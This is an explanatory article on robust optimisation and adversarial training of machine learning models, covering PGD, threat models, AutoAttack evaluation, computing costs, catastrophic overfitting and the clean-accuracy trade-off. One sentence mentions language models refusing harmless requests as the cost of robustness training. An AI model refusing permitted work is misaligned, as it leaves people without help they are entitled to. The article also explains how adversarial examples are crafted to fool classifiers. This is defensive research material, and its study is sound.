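# Costs and Benefits of Robust Optimisation for Training Machine Learning Models

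## What does robust optimisation change in the training of a model?

Robust optimisation chooses a machine learning model's parameters so that the model does as well as possible in the worst case within a stated set of possibilities, whereas standard training aims for good performance on average. When somebody can choose the inputs, as a spammer can, or when the people a model serves after release differ from those in its training data, a model with a low average error can still be almost certain to fail in particular cases. Robust optimisation protects against the cases that the developer put into the set, but it takes more computing time, data and engineering effort, and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

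### From the average loss to the worst loss

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. The developer has $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ scores the model's output for input $x$ when the right answer is $y$: close to zero for a confident correct answer, large for a confident wrong one. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for

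$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i),$$

that is, the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training data. The formula contains nothing about inputs that lie close to a training example without being one.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in whichever direction raised the loss. People can still read the altered digits, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered within agreed limits so that the model errs.

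Robust optimisation over inputs puts a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input and $S$ is the perturbation set, the changes that the model should withstand. For colour images, $S$ often contains all changes of at most 8 to each pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change in $S$ for each example separately, and the outer minimisation finds parameters that keep the resulting losses low. The inner maximisation takes the parameters as fixed, so the objective accounts for an opponent who already knows the finished model.

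In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this min-max problem the basis of adversarial training for neural networks, with an expectation over the data in place of the average in the formula above. The formulation is attractive because its goal doesn't depend on a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for some input, no change within $S$ makes the model err on that input, whatever method an attacker uses.

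The idea is much older than neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 onwards developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcomes. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, later built a field on this rule. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys that field. An early model by Soyster protected a plan against every uncertain number taking its worst value at once. In the late 1990s Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and El Ghaoui and colleagues, used sets of possible values whose size the planner can adjust to choose how much performance to give up for protection.

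Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with an investor who divides money among ten assets using 300 past monthly returns. When returns matched the historical record exactly, the portfolio optimised for that record beat the robust ones, but it lowered the probability of loss by at most 2–3%. When they shifted every return at random by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio beat it every time. The robust problems were also faster to solve, with 600 taking just under ten minutes, compared with 5.2 hours for eight instances of the exact probabilistic problem. Robust optimisation does not save computing time for neural networks, and a linear model shows why.

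### A linear example

A classifier with three input features might have weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. For the input (1, 0.5, 1), the score is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is well above zero, so the output is "yes".

Suppose an attacker can move each feature by at most $e$. The most damaging change lowers every feature with a positive weight by $e$ and raises every feature with a negative weight by $e$. The score then falls by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the worst score is 2.0 − 3.5$e$. At $e$ = 0.2, the altered input is (0.8, 0.7, 0.8), the score is 1.3, and the label stays the same. At $e$ = 0.6, the input becomes (0.4, 1.1, 0.4), the score is −0.1, and the label flips. The attacker can flip the label once $e$ exceeds 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57.

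A second classifier, with weights (1, 0, 1), also gives this input a score of 2.0, so on this example the average loss used in standard training is the same for both. But its absolute weights add up to only 2, so its worst score at $e$ = 0.6 is 0.8, which is still a yes. The min-max objective therefore gives the two models different losses.

The loss of score also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. Suppose the attacker's limit applies to the total (Euclidean) length of the change, which can be at most $e$, rather than to each feature separately. The loss of score is then $e$ times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is about 2.29 for the first classifier. At $e$ = 0.6 the score falls to 0.63, so the label stays the same. Bertsimas and colleagues give the general rule for linear problems that each way of measuring the change has a matching way of measuring the weights.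 A claim that a classifier is "robust at 0.6" therefore means little without a statement of how the change is measured.

With three features, the attacker needs a large $e$ to move the score far. With thousands, the sum of absolute weights can be very large, so a small $e$ can be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main source of adversarial examples. If $n$ features have weights of average size $m$, the score can move by $e \times m \times n$, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than $e$. For example, a thousand features with weights of average size 0.1 and a limit of 0.05 allow a shift of 5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it raises the score through some features and lowers it through others.

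Robust training adds almost no computation for a linear model. A formula gives the inner maximum exactly, so the developer can add the term $e$ times the sum of absolute weights to the loss. A deep network has no such formula, so the developer has to search for the damaging change repeatedly as training updates the parameters.

### One adversarial training step

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one number per feature that gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that feature rises. Each search step computes

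$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves anything that has strayed outside the perturbation set around the original $x$ back to the nearest permitted point. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

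Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8 per pixel value and seven search steps of size 2. One training step on a batch of images runs like this:

1. Start each image at a random point within its permitted range.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each pixel value by 2, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
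4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
5. Repeat the last three operations until the search has made seven moves.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their original labels, and adjust the parameters to lower that loss.

A pixel value of 120, for instance, may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, the value increases to 125, 127, and then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. Standard training performs only the sixth operation, on unaltered images. The seven extra gradient computations account for most of the added computing.

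The sixth operation treats the altered images as fixed, but the worst change to each image depends on the parameters being updated, so the step might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at the altered images does give a direction that lowers it, provided that the function is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. The loss on altered training images fell steadily during training. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

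The strength of the search for adversarial examples greatly affects the trained model. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single large step and split the training loss equally between clean and altered images. Their network's error fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on one-step adversarial examples and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits. But Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation limits, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and had no robustness against PGD. The loss was low on the changes produced by the one-step search but high on other allowed changes. They also saw small networks give every image the same label after PGD training, although standard training of the same networks worked.

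### Worst cases over populations and over parameters

Inputs are only one place to put the maximum. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) puts it over data distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta, x, y)].$$

Here $Q$ is a possible source of data, $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of sources the developer takes seriously, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over data from $Q$. This formulation suits the situation Bertsimas and colleagues describe, in which a decision-maker does not know the true distribution but can confine it to a set. If that set is a short list of known groups, such as the patients of different hospitals, the maximum is the average loss of the worst-off group, and finding it requires no search over altered inputs.

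A third version moves the parameters themselves. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimise

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \rho}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta + v, x_i, y_i),$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here $v$ is a shift of the parameters and $\rho$ limits its length. Training therefore looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, and avoids a narrow dip surrounded by high loss. The motive is generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data of the ordinary kind; Foret and colleagues derive a bound on the expected loss on new data that contains this neighbourhood maximum.

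Each update takes two gradient computations. The first gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the method shifts the parameters by $\rho$ in that direction. The second gives the gradient at the shifted point, which the method applies to the original parameters. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the standard runs train for up to twice as many passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the method still reduced one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%, and it also coped well with wrong labels in the training data. Researchers continue to rework the method. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) offers what its subtitle calls "a more faithful and effective implementation". The method is not a security measure, because the formula uses the original inputs $x_i$ and its maximum does not cover changes an attacker could make to them.

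### Attackers and measures

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker's goal depends on the setting. Someone attacking an image classifier may be content with any error, or may need one particular wrong label. A malware author wants malicious files to pass as harmless and gains nothing from harmless files being flagged. The perturbation set represents what the attacker can do, and small pixel changes are a convenient stand-in for most real attacks. A malware author, for example, may rewrite as much of a file as they like as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly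 limited". They defend it as a well-defined exercise because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though success under it does not imply robustness to those attackers.

A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming the white-box case, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once its design leaks. A model that resists white-box attacks also resists black-box attacks, but the converse does not hold.

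Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test data. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test data altered by a specified attack, and the specification matters, as the results of Mądry and colleagues for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show:

| Test images, with a limit of 8 per pixel value | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
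| Black-box: 7-step PGD on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Black-box: 7-step PGD on a copy with standard training | 86.0% |

The same network has four robust accuracies, ranging from 45.8% to 86.0%. Reporting only the highest would make the defence appear to have almost no weaknesses.

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model misclassifies once they are attacked. For 20-step PGD in the table, this is (87.3 − 45.8)/87.3, or about 48%, assuming the attack corrected none of the model's original mistakes. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must have been classified correctly. Counting every wrong answer after the attack as a share of all inputs would give 54% for the same network, so success rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

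Robust accuracy measured with an attack is also always an upper bound, because a better attack might find damaging changes that the first one missed. Only certified robustness, a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the prediction for a given input, rules that out. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD itself. Its fixed step size can be a poor choice, and when a network is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then makes no progress, and the network looks robust. They demonstrated this by dividing a published CIFAR-10 model's output scores by a constant, which changed none of its decisions but made the same attack far more effective.

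Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become the common test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, instead queries the model up to 5,000 times, which makes it useful against networks whose gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had collected AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

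Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks cannot anticipate every new defence, and Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs against a particular defence, the most important part of any evaluation. They also argue that searching for worst cases is useful even when there is no attacker. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million of them, but a deliberate search may find the fault.

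All these measures concern evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the United States standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion separately from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model during development, and from model extraction, the theft of a model. Adversarial training on inputs addresses neither poisoning nor extraction. Its inner search starts from the training examples and assumes their labels are correct, so if an attacker has planted false labels, the procedure trains the model to predict them throughout the perturbation set. The objective has no term for preventing theft. Yet theft can weaken the protection against evasion, because a faithful copy lets a black-box attacker compute the gradients he lacked. In the table above, the same seven-step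 attack left the network 64.2% accurate when the attacker worked from a separately trained copy, and 50.0% accurate when he had the network itself.

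## How much more computing does adversarial training need?

Adversarial training with seven search steps before every update takes less than eight times as much computing as ordinary training. Each search step computes a gradient, as the update does, but requires only part of the work that goes into an update.

A forward pass computes the network's output from an input, layer by layer. The backward pass then returns from the loss to the input, and at each layer it makes two calculations, each about as large as the forward one. One yields the gradient with respect to the layer's input, which the preceding layer needs. The other yields the gradient with respect to the layer's own parameters, which only the update needs. A standard training step therefore costs about as much as three forward passes. During the search for a damaging input the parameters stay fixed, so the program can skip their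 gradients, and each PGD step costs about two forward passes. With $K$ search steps and then an ordinary update on the altered images, the cost as a multiple of a standard step is

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}.$$

For ten search steps this gives 23/3, or about 7.7, where the naive count gives 11.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated that their ten-step adversarial training needs 9 times as much computing as ordinary training. They used a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on altered ones by comparing the network's outputs for the two. The search for each altered image takes as much computing as 20 forward passes, plus one to get the clean reference output. The loss then takes two more forward passes, one for each version of the image, and a backward pass through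 both versions, equivalent to four forward passes. The total is 27, compared with 3 for ordinary training. A tool that counts a program's arithmetic operations gave the same total. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that reusing the first clean output would save one pass.

### Measured time and energy

The number of arithmetic operations only roughly predicts training time. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed PGD training of a small MNIST network on one RTX 3090 graphics card. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 5.4 + 2.65$K$ seconds, and they attribute the fixed 5.4 seconds to standard training. The last column below shows their times divided by 5.4.

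| Search steps | Cost in forward passes | Multiple by count | Multiple by the clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 13 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 23 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 83 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

The measured slowdown is probably smaller than the count of computations suggests because some work, such as loading the images, happens once per training step however long the search for adversarial examples is.

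*The Trust Tax of Privacy and Robustness*, an IEEE conference paper by Kandakatla, reports a lower multiple still. PGD training took 4.07 times as long as standard training and used 4.07 times as much energy. These figures are averages of three runs, which trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with one NVIDIA V100 card. The attack used ten PGD steps and changes of at most 8 to each pixel value. The adversarially trained model reached 60.2% robust accuracy, but only against the same attack used in training, and Kandakatla acknowledges that AutoAttack would probably give a lower figure. The paper reports 86.7% clean accuracy for the standard model but gives no figure for the adversarially trained one, so it doesn't show how the defence affected clean accuracy.

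Its result for text is hard to believe. PGD training of DistilBERT, a compact language model, on a sentiment task took about 1.0 times as much computing as standard training. Kandakatla suggests that the model and dataset were so small that other overheads dominated. But DistilBERT has 66.4 million parameters, about six times as many as the image network, and ten extra rounds of forward and backward passes through it must add to the computing needed. The study also doesn't explain what a limit of 8/255 means for a sentence. For its third task, sales prediction from tabular data, it reports only the computing needed for privacy protection. The pass count applies to tabular neural networks too, but that sales model has just 2,400 parameters, so even a large multiple of its training computation would be trivial.

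For image models with ten search steps, the measured multiples are 4 and 6, and the counted multiples are 7.7 and 9. The counts are sensible for a first budget, but timing a few hundred training steps on the intended hardware gives a better figure and takes very little computing.

### Cheaper ways to search

Most attempts to reduce the computation target the search for perturbations. "Free" adversarial training gets the input gradient from the same backward pass that computes the parameter gradient. The developer feeds each batch to the network several times in a row. Each time, the program uses the parameter gradient to update the network and the input gradient to strengthen the perturbation for the next repeat. To keep the total computation near that of standard training, the developer makes proportionally fewer passes through the dataset. However, each perturbation is slightly out of date,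 because the parameters have changed since the program computed it.

Single-step training keeps the separate search but cuts it to one large step. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). By the count above, each training step needs 5/3 as much computing as a standard step.

Such methods are hard to compare when research groups use different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each under the same conditions, without extra data. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs of ResNet-18, each trained for 100 epochs.

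| Training method | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 6,954 | 1.30 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD with averaged parameters | 7,027 | 1.39 | 82.4% | 50.5% |
| Free training | 1,979 | 1.40 | 75.2% | 44.3% |
| Single step from a random start (FGSM-RS) | 1,902 | 1.39 | 77.7% | 43.1% |
| Single step with gradient alignment (GradAlign) | 5,612 | 2.01 | 79.4% | 48.0% |
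| Single step with an output penalty (NuAT) | 2,937 | 1.90 | 81.0% | 50.1% |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this depends on which PGD result they are compared with. Pan and Yao tested the fast methods with a running average of the parameters, which tends to be more robust than the final parameters, so the fair comparison is with PGD using the same averaging, which scores 50.5%. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and altered images, scores 0.4 points lower but takes 42% of the time, which is a good trade-off. Free training appears to equal PGD without averaging but is six points behind PGD with it.

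Memory is a smaller worry. PGD has the lowest peak memory use in the table because its search steps run one after another and can reuse the same memory. Some fast methods need more, and one in the benchmark reached 3.66 GB, which would matter to a developer whose model already fills the graphics card's memory.

Attacking fewer examples also saves computing. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked only a quarter of each batch and trained on the rest unaltered. They favoured images with a small margin, the gap between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one, reasoning that the network learns little from attacks on images it classifies confidently. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 40.3% robust accuracy against 40-step PGD, compared with 38.0% for PGD training on every image and 30.2% for attacking a random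 quarter. A second selection rule, based on how well an image's gradient agrees with that of its batch, reached 32.2%.

Attacking a quarter of the images should cut the number of passes by about 60%, but training time fell by only 22%, from 255.6 minutes to 198.5. Ye and colleagues describe this saving as nearly twofold. Their full-PGD baseline is also weak, since Pan and Yao's plain PGD model, with the same architecture, kept 46.3% accuracy against a 50-step attack. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack as one of their tests but report no result for it. The experiment supports little more than the claim that choosing images by margin is better than choosing them at random.

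Johnson and Rim train without searching for adversarial examples. Their activation function makes the network nearly linear around each input, and they use the pattern of active and inactive units to find the directions in which the output is most sensitive. They compute the corresponding output changes during the forward pass and add a penalty when such a change would alter the prediction. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, 2.4 times as long as in standard training. An epoch with 40 PGD steps took 8.7 times as long as theirs.

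The method matched 40-step PGD training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, but changes that small barely hurt an undefended network. At 1.2%, the standard model was 99.1% accurate under AutoAttack and both defended models were 99.2% accurate. At 15%, accuracy was 17.5% for the standard model, 60.3% for the faster method and 76.0% for 40-step PGD. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and make no claim for larger images. They also kept the best of 25 random initialisations, and 25 runs at 12.7 seconds an epoch take longer than two runs of 40-step PGD.

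### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack used in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this in FGSM training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on test data declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains.

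A collapsed network resists only the changes that the training search produces, the same weakness that Mądry and colleagues saw in their one-step models. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high when the step changed pixel values by 6 but dropped sharply when the step changed them by 2, so a smaller change did more damage than a larger one. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an early symptom is a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss goes down when the search step should raise it. Once these become common, the developer is still using the extra computing that adversarial training needs, but the result is close to that of standard training.

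This collapse doesn't show up in the ordinary training log. Pan saved the network every 100 batches and found that, between two neighbouring checkpoints, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Even a multi-step test can miss the collapse if it is weak. Accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% afterwards. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%. Because the loss hardly changes in that direction, gradient descent does almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

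The simplest remedy is to start the single step from a random point in the perturbation set, so that the network can't adapt to just a few fixed points. This adds almost no computation but is unreliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of more than five points across three runs, against 0.15 for PGD with averaged parameters. GradAlign, which penalises differences between the input gradients at neighbouring points, is more consistent, but the table shows that its extra computation cancels most of the time saved. Penalising the abnormal examples is much faster. Combined with extra random noise, it took 1,864 seconds and reached 47.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

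SORA adapts the size of the step. It compares the input gradient before the step, $g$, with the gradient after it, $g'$, which the update's backward pass supplies at almost no extra cost. From these it keeps a running average $v$ of the ratio $\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g' / \|g\|_1$, and sets the largest allowed step for the next batch to

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right).$$

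If the loss rises in a straight line, the two gradients match, $v$ is close to 1, and the method allows the longest step. If the slope has halved by the end of the step, $v$ is 0.5, and with the published setting of $\alpha_0$ = 0.02 the limit on the step is 0.04, or about 10 on the 0–255 scale. If the slope has fallen to zero, the limit is about 5. For each pixel value, the program then draws a random step between zero and that limit.

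On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always chose the longest step, so it rarely adapted the step length. Its gains came on harder data. On PathMNIST, a collection of microscope images of tissue, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while two earlier remedies ended below 2%. On ImageNet-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, its lead was smaller, at 18.6% against 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues ran the rival methods with settings published for other datasets, which partly explains the gap on PathMNIST. When they searched for better settings, they found either none that worked well on PathMNIST or ones that reduced accuracy on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

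At the end of each epoch, Pan's remedy measures robust accuracy on held-out images and, if it has dropped by more than a threshold, resets the parameters to their running average. No run with this reset collapsed, and the runs reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about the same as Pan and Yao's 50.49% for averaged PGD. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they beat multi-step training by 0.25 points with about half the computation. The reset works only if the running average is still robust. It is with Pan's own training method, which adds penalties on output differences, but not with plain FGSM training, where the average loses robustness too.

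These results make single-step training a reasonable choice for small image models, if someone tests the finished network with a strong multi-step attack. The PathMNIST results show that a remedy that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on a company's own images.

### From one step to the whole bill

The multiple for one training step is a poor guide to the final bill. Pan and Yao's PGD run took just under two hours, which would cost about five dollars at the $2.48 an hour that Kandakatla assumed for a rented V100. Saving three dollars of that is not a good reason to choose a weaker defence.

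Training larger models on more data can take far more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust CIFAR-10 model on 500 million examples, mostly synthetic images from generative models, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. The run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. At the processing speed they assume for an H100, a data-centre card, one card would need about 27 days of uninterrupted work, and real runs are slower. Generating the images takes additional computing. The whole project, with 238 training runs, used more than $10^{22}$ operations, but most of those runs served to find out how robustness grows with scale. A developer who wants one model can get that information from the published results.

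Tuning also multiplies the computing needed, and reports of "fast" methods tend to leave it out. Teymourian and colleagues argue that many of these methods need separate settings for each dataset and network to avoid collapse, which defeats their purpose. Ten trial runs that each need a third as much computing as a PGD run use more in total than three PGD runs. Collapse adds further computing because failed runs have to be repeated. Without the reset, half of the runs of Pan's method on CIFAR-10 failed, so a developer would need two attempts on average to get one usable model, which would reduce the method's advantage over PGD.

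Testing also adds to the computing needed, and can take more than standard training. Square Attack, the last part of AutoAttack, may use its full 5,000 queries on every image that has survived the other attacks. If a CIFAR-10 model withstands every attack on half of the 10,000 test images, Square Attack alone needs 25 million forward passes. Standard training for 100 epochs on 50,000 images takes the equivalent of 15 million forward passes, and ten-step PGD training takes 115 million. To save computing, Bartoldson and colleagues used 40-step PGD for most of their measurements. It needs far less computing than AutoAttack and gives robust accuracies about one point higher. A developer can do the same while comparing candidate models and run AutoAttack only on the one chosen. Proofs of robustness also need computing for verification.

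Each retraining on fresh data requires the extra training computation and the robust evaluation again. Some of the tuning also has to be repeated when the data or the architecture changes enough that the old settings no longer work well. Synthetic images can be reused as long as the task stays the same.

Adversarial training doesn't change the computation needed for inference (running the finished model) if the architecture stays the same, because the search for damaging inputs happens only during training. Inference needs more computation only if the developer chooses a larger network to recover lost accuracy. The increase then applies to every prediction, and for a busy service the total can exceed the computation used for training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it.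 A 79-million-parameter network, trained on more data with the same computation, was one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack and needed less than a third of the computation to run. They estimate that using a model half the most training-efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation.

A developer can avoid most of the training computation by fine-tuning a published robust model. Each step takes as much computation as before, but far fewer steps are needed. Five epochs of ten-step PGD take as much computation as 38 standard epochs, or 38% of a 100-epoch standard run from scratch, and the original developer has already produced the synthetic data and done the tuning. Fine-tuning makes sense when the new task uses similar images and the published model was trained for the same perturbation set. It is seldom an option for tabular data, because a network trained on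 one company's columns cannot be applied to another's. It also does not reduce the computation needed for evaluation, because robustness on the old task does not guarantee robustness on the new one.

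## What else does a model lose when it is trained for the worst case?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and the drop grows with the size of the perturbation set. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained versions of a CIFAR-10 network with different limits on how much each pixel value could change, and attacked each version within its training limit.

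| Limit per pixel value (0–255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after standard training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard training) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

After robust training with a limit of 8, the network misclassified 20.4% of ordinary photographs, compared with 7.8% after standard training. Training on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images recovered five points of accuracy on ordinary photographs but lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. With language models, the comparable loss is that they refuse harmless requests.

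Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained models on small samples of MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy because the altered digits served as extra training examples. This benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually standard training gave higher clean accuracy.

### A task in which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is for an artificial task. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each example also has, say, 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time.

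Averaging 10,000 weak features divides the noise by 100, to 0.01, and leaves the signal at 0.03. The signal is then three times the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same attack reduces the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

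Every other classifier faces the same conflict. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so a positive example with a correct strong feature looks like an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer and therefore gets one wrong. Strong features are correct 19 times as often as they are wrong, so each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the highest possible robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

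Standard training favours the weak features because they give the lower average error. Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives them no weight, since each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.03 to the score on average but lets the attacker subtract 0.06. More data would not resolve this conflict, which comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. They also found that the input gradients of robust networks are easier for people to interpret.

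### Whether real images impose the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the two classes in this task overlap, unlike those in standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 in some pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 can't make them identical, because changing both images closes the gap by at most 16. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the smallest gap is 24 once three duplicate or noisy images are removed.

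When classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier must exist. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest image, out of all the images that could belong to any class. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still closest to its own class.

The proof gives no practical way to find this classifier. A developer has 50,000 training images, not every possible image, and a new photograph may be far from all of them, including those of its own class. Yang and colleagues showed how much this matters by training networks and attacking them with ten-step PGD.

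| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy, training images | Clean accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 97.7% | 93.5% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 96.2% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.3% |

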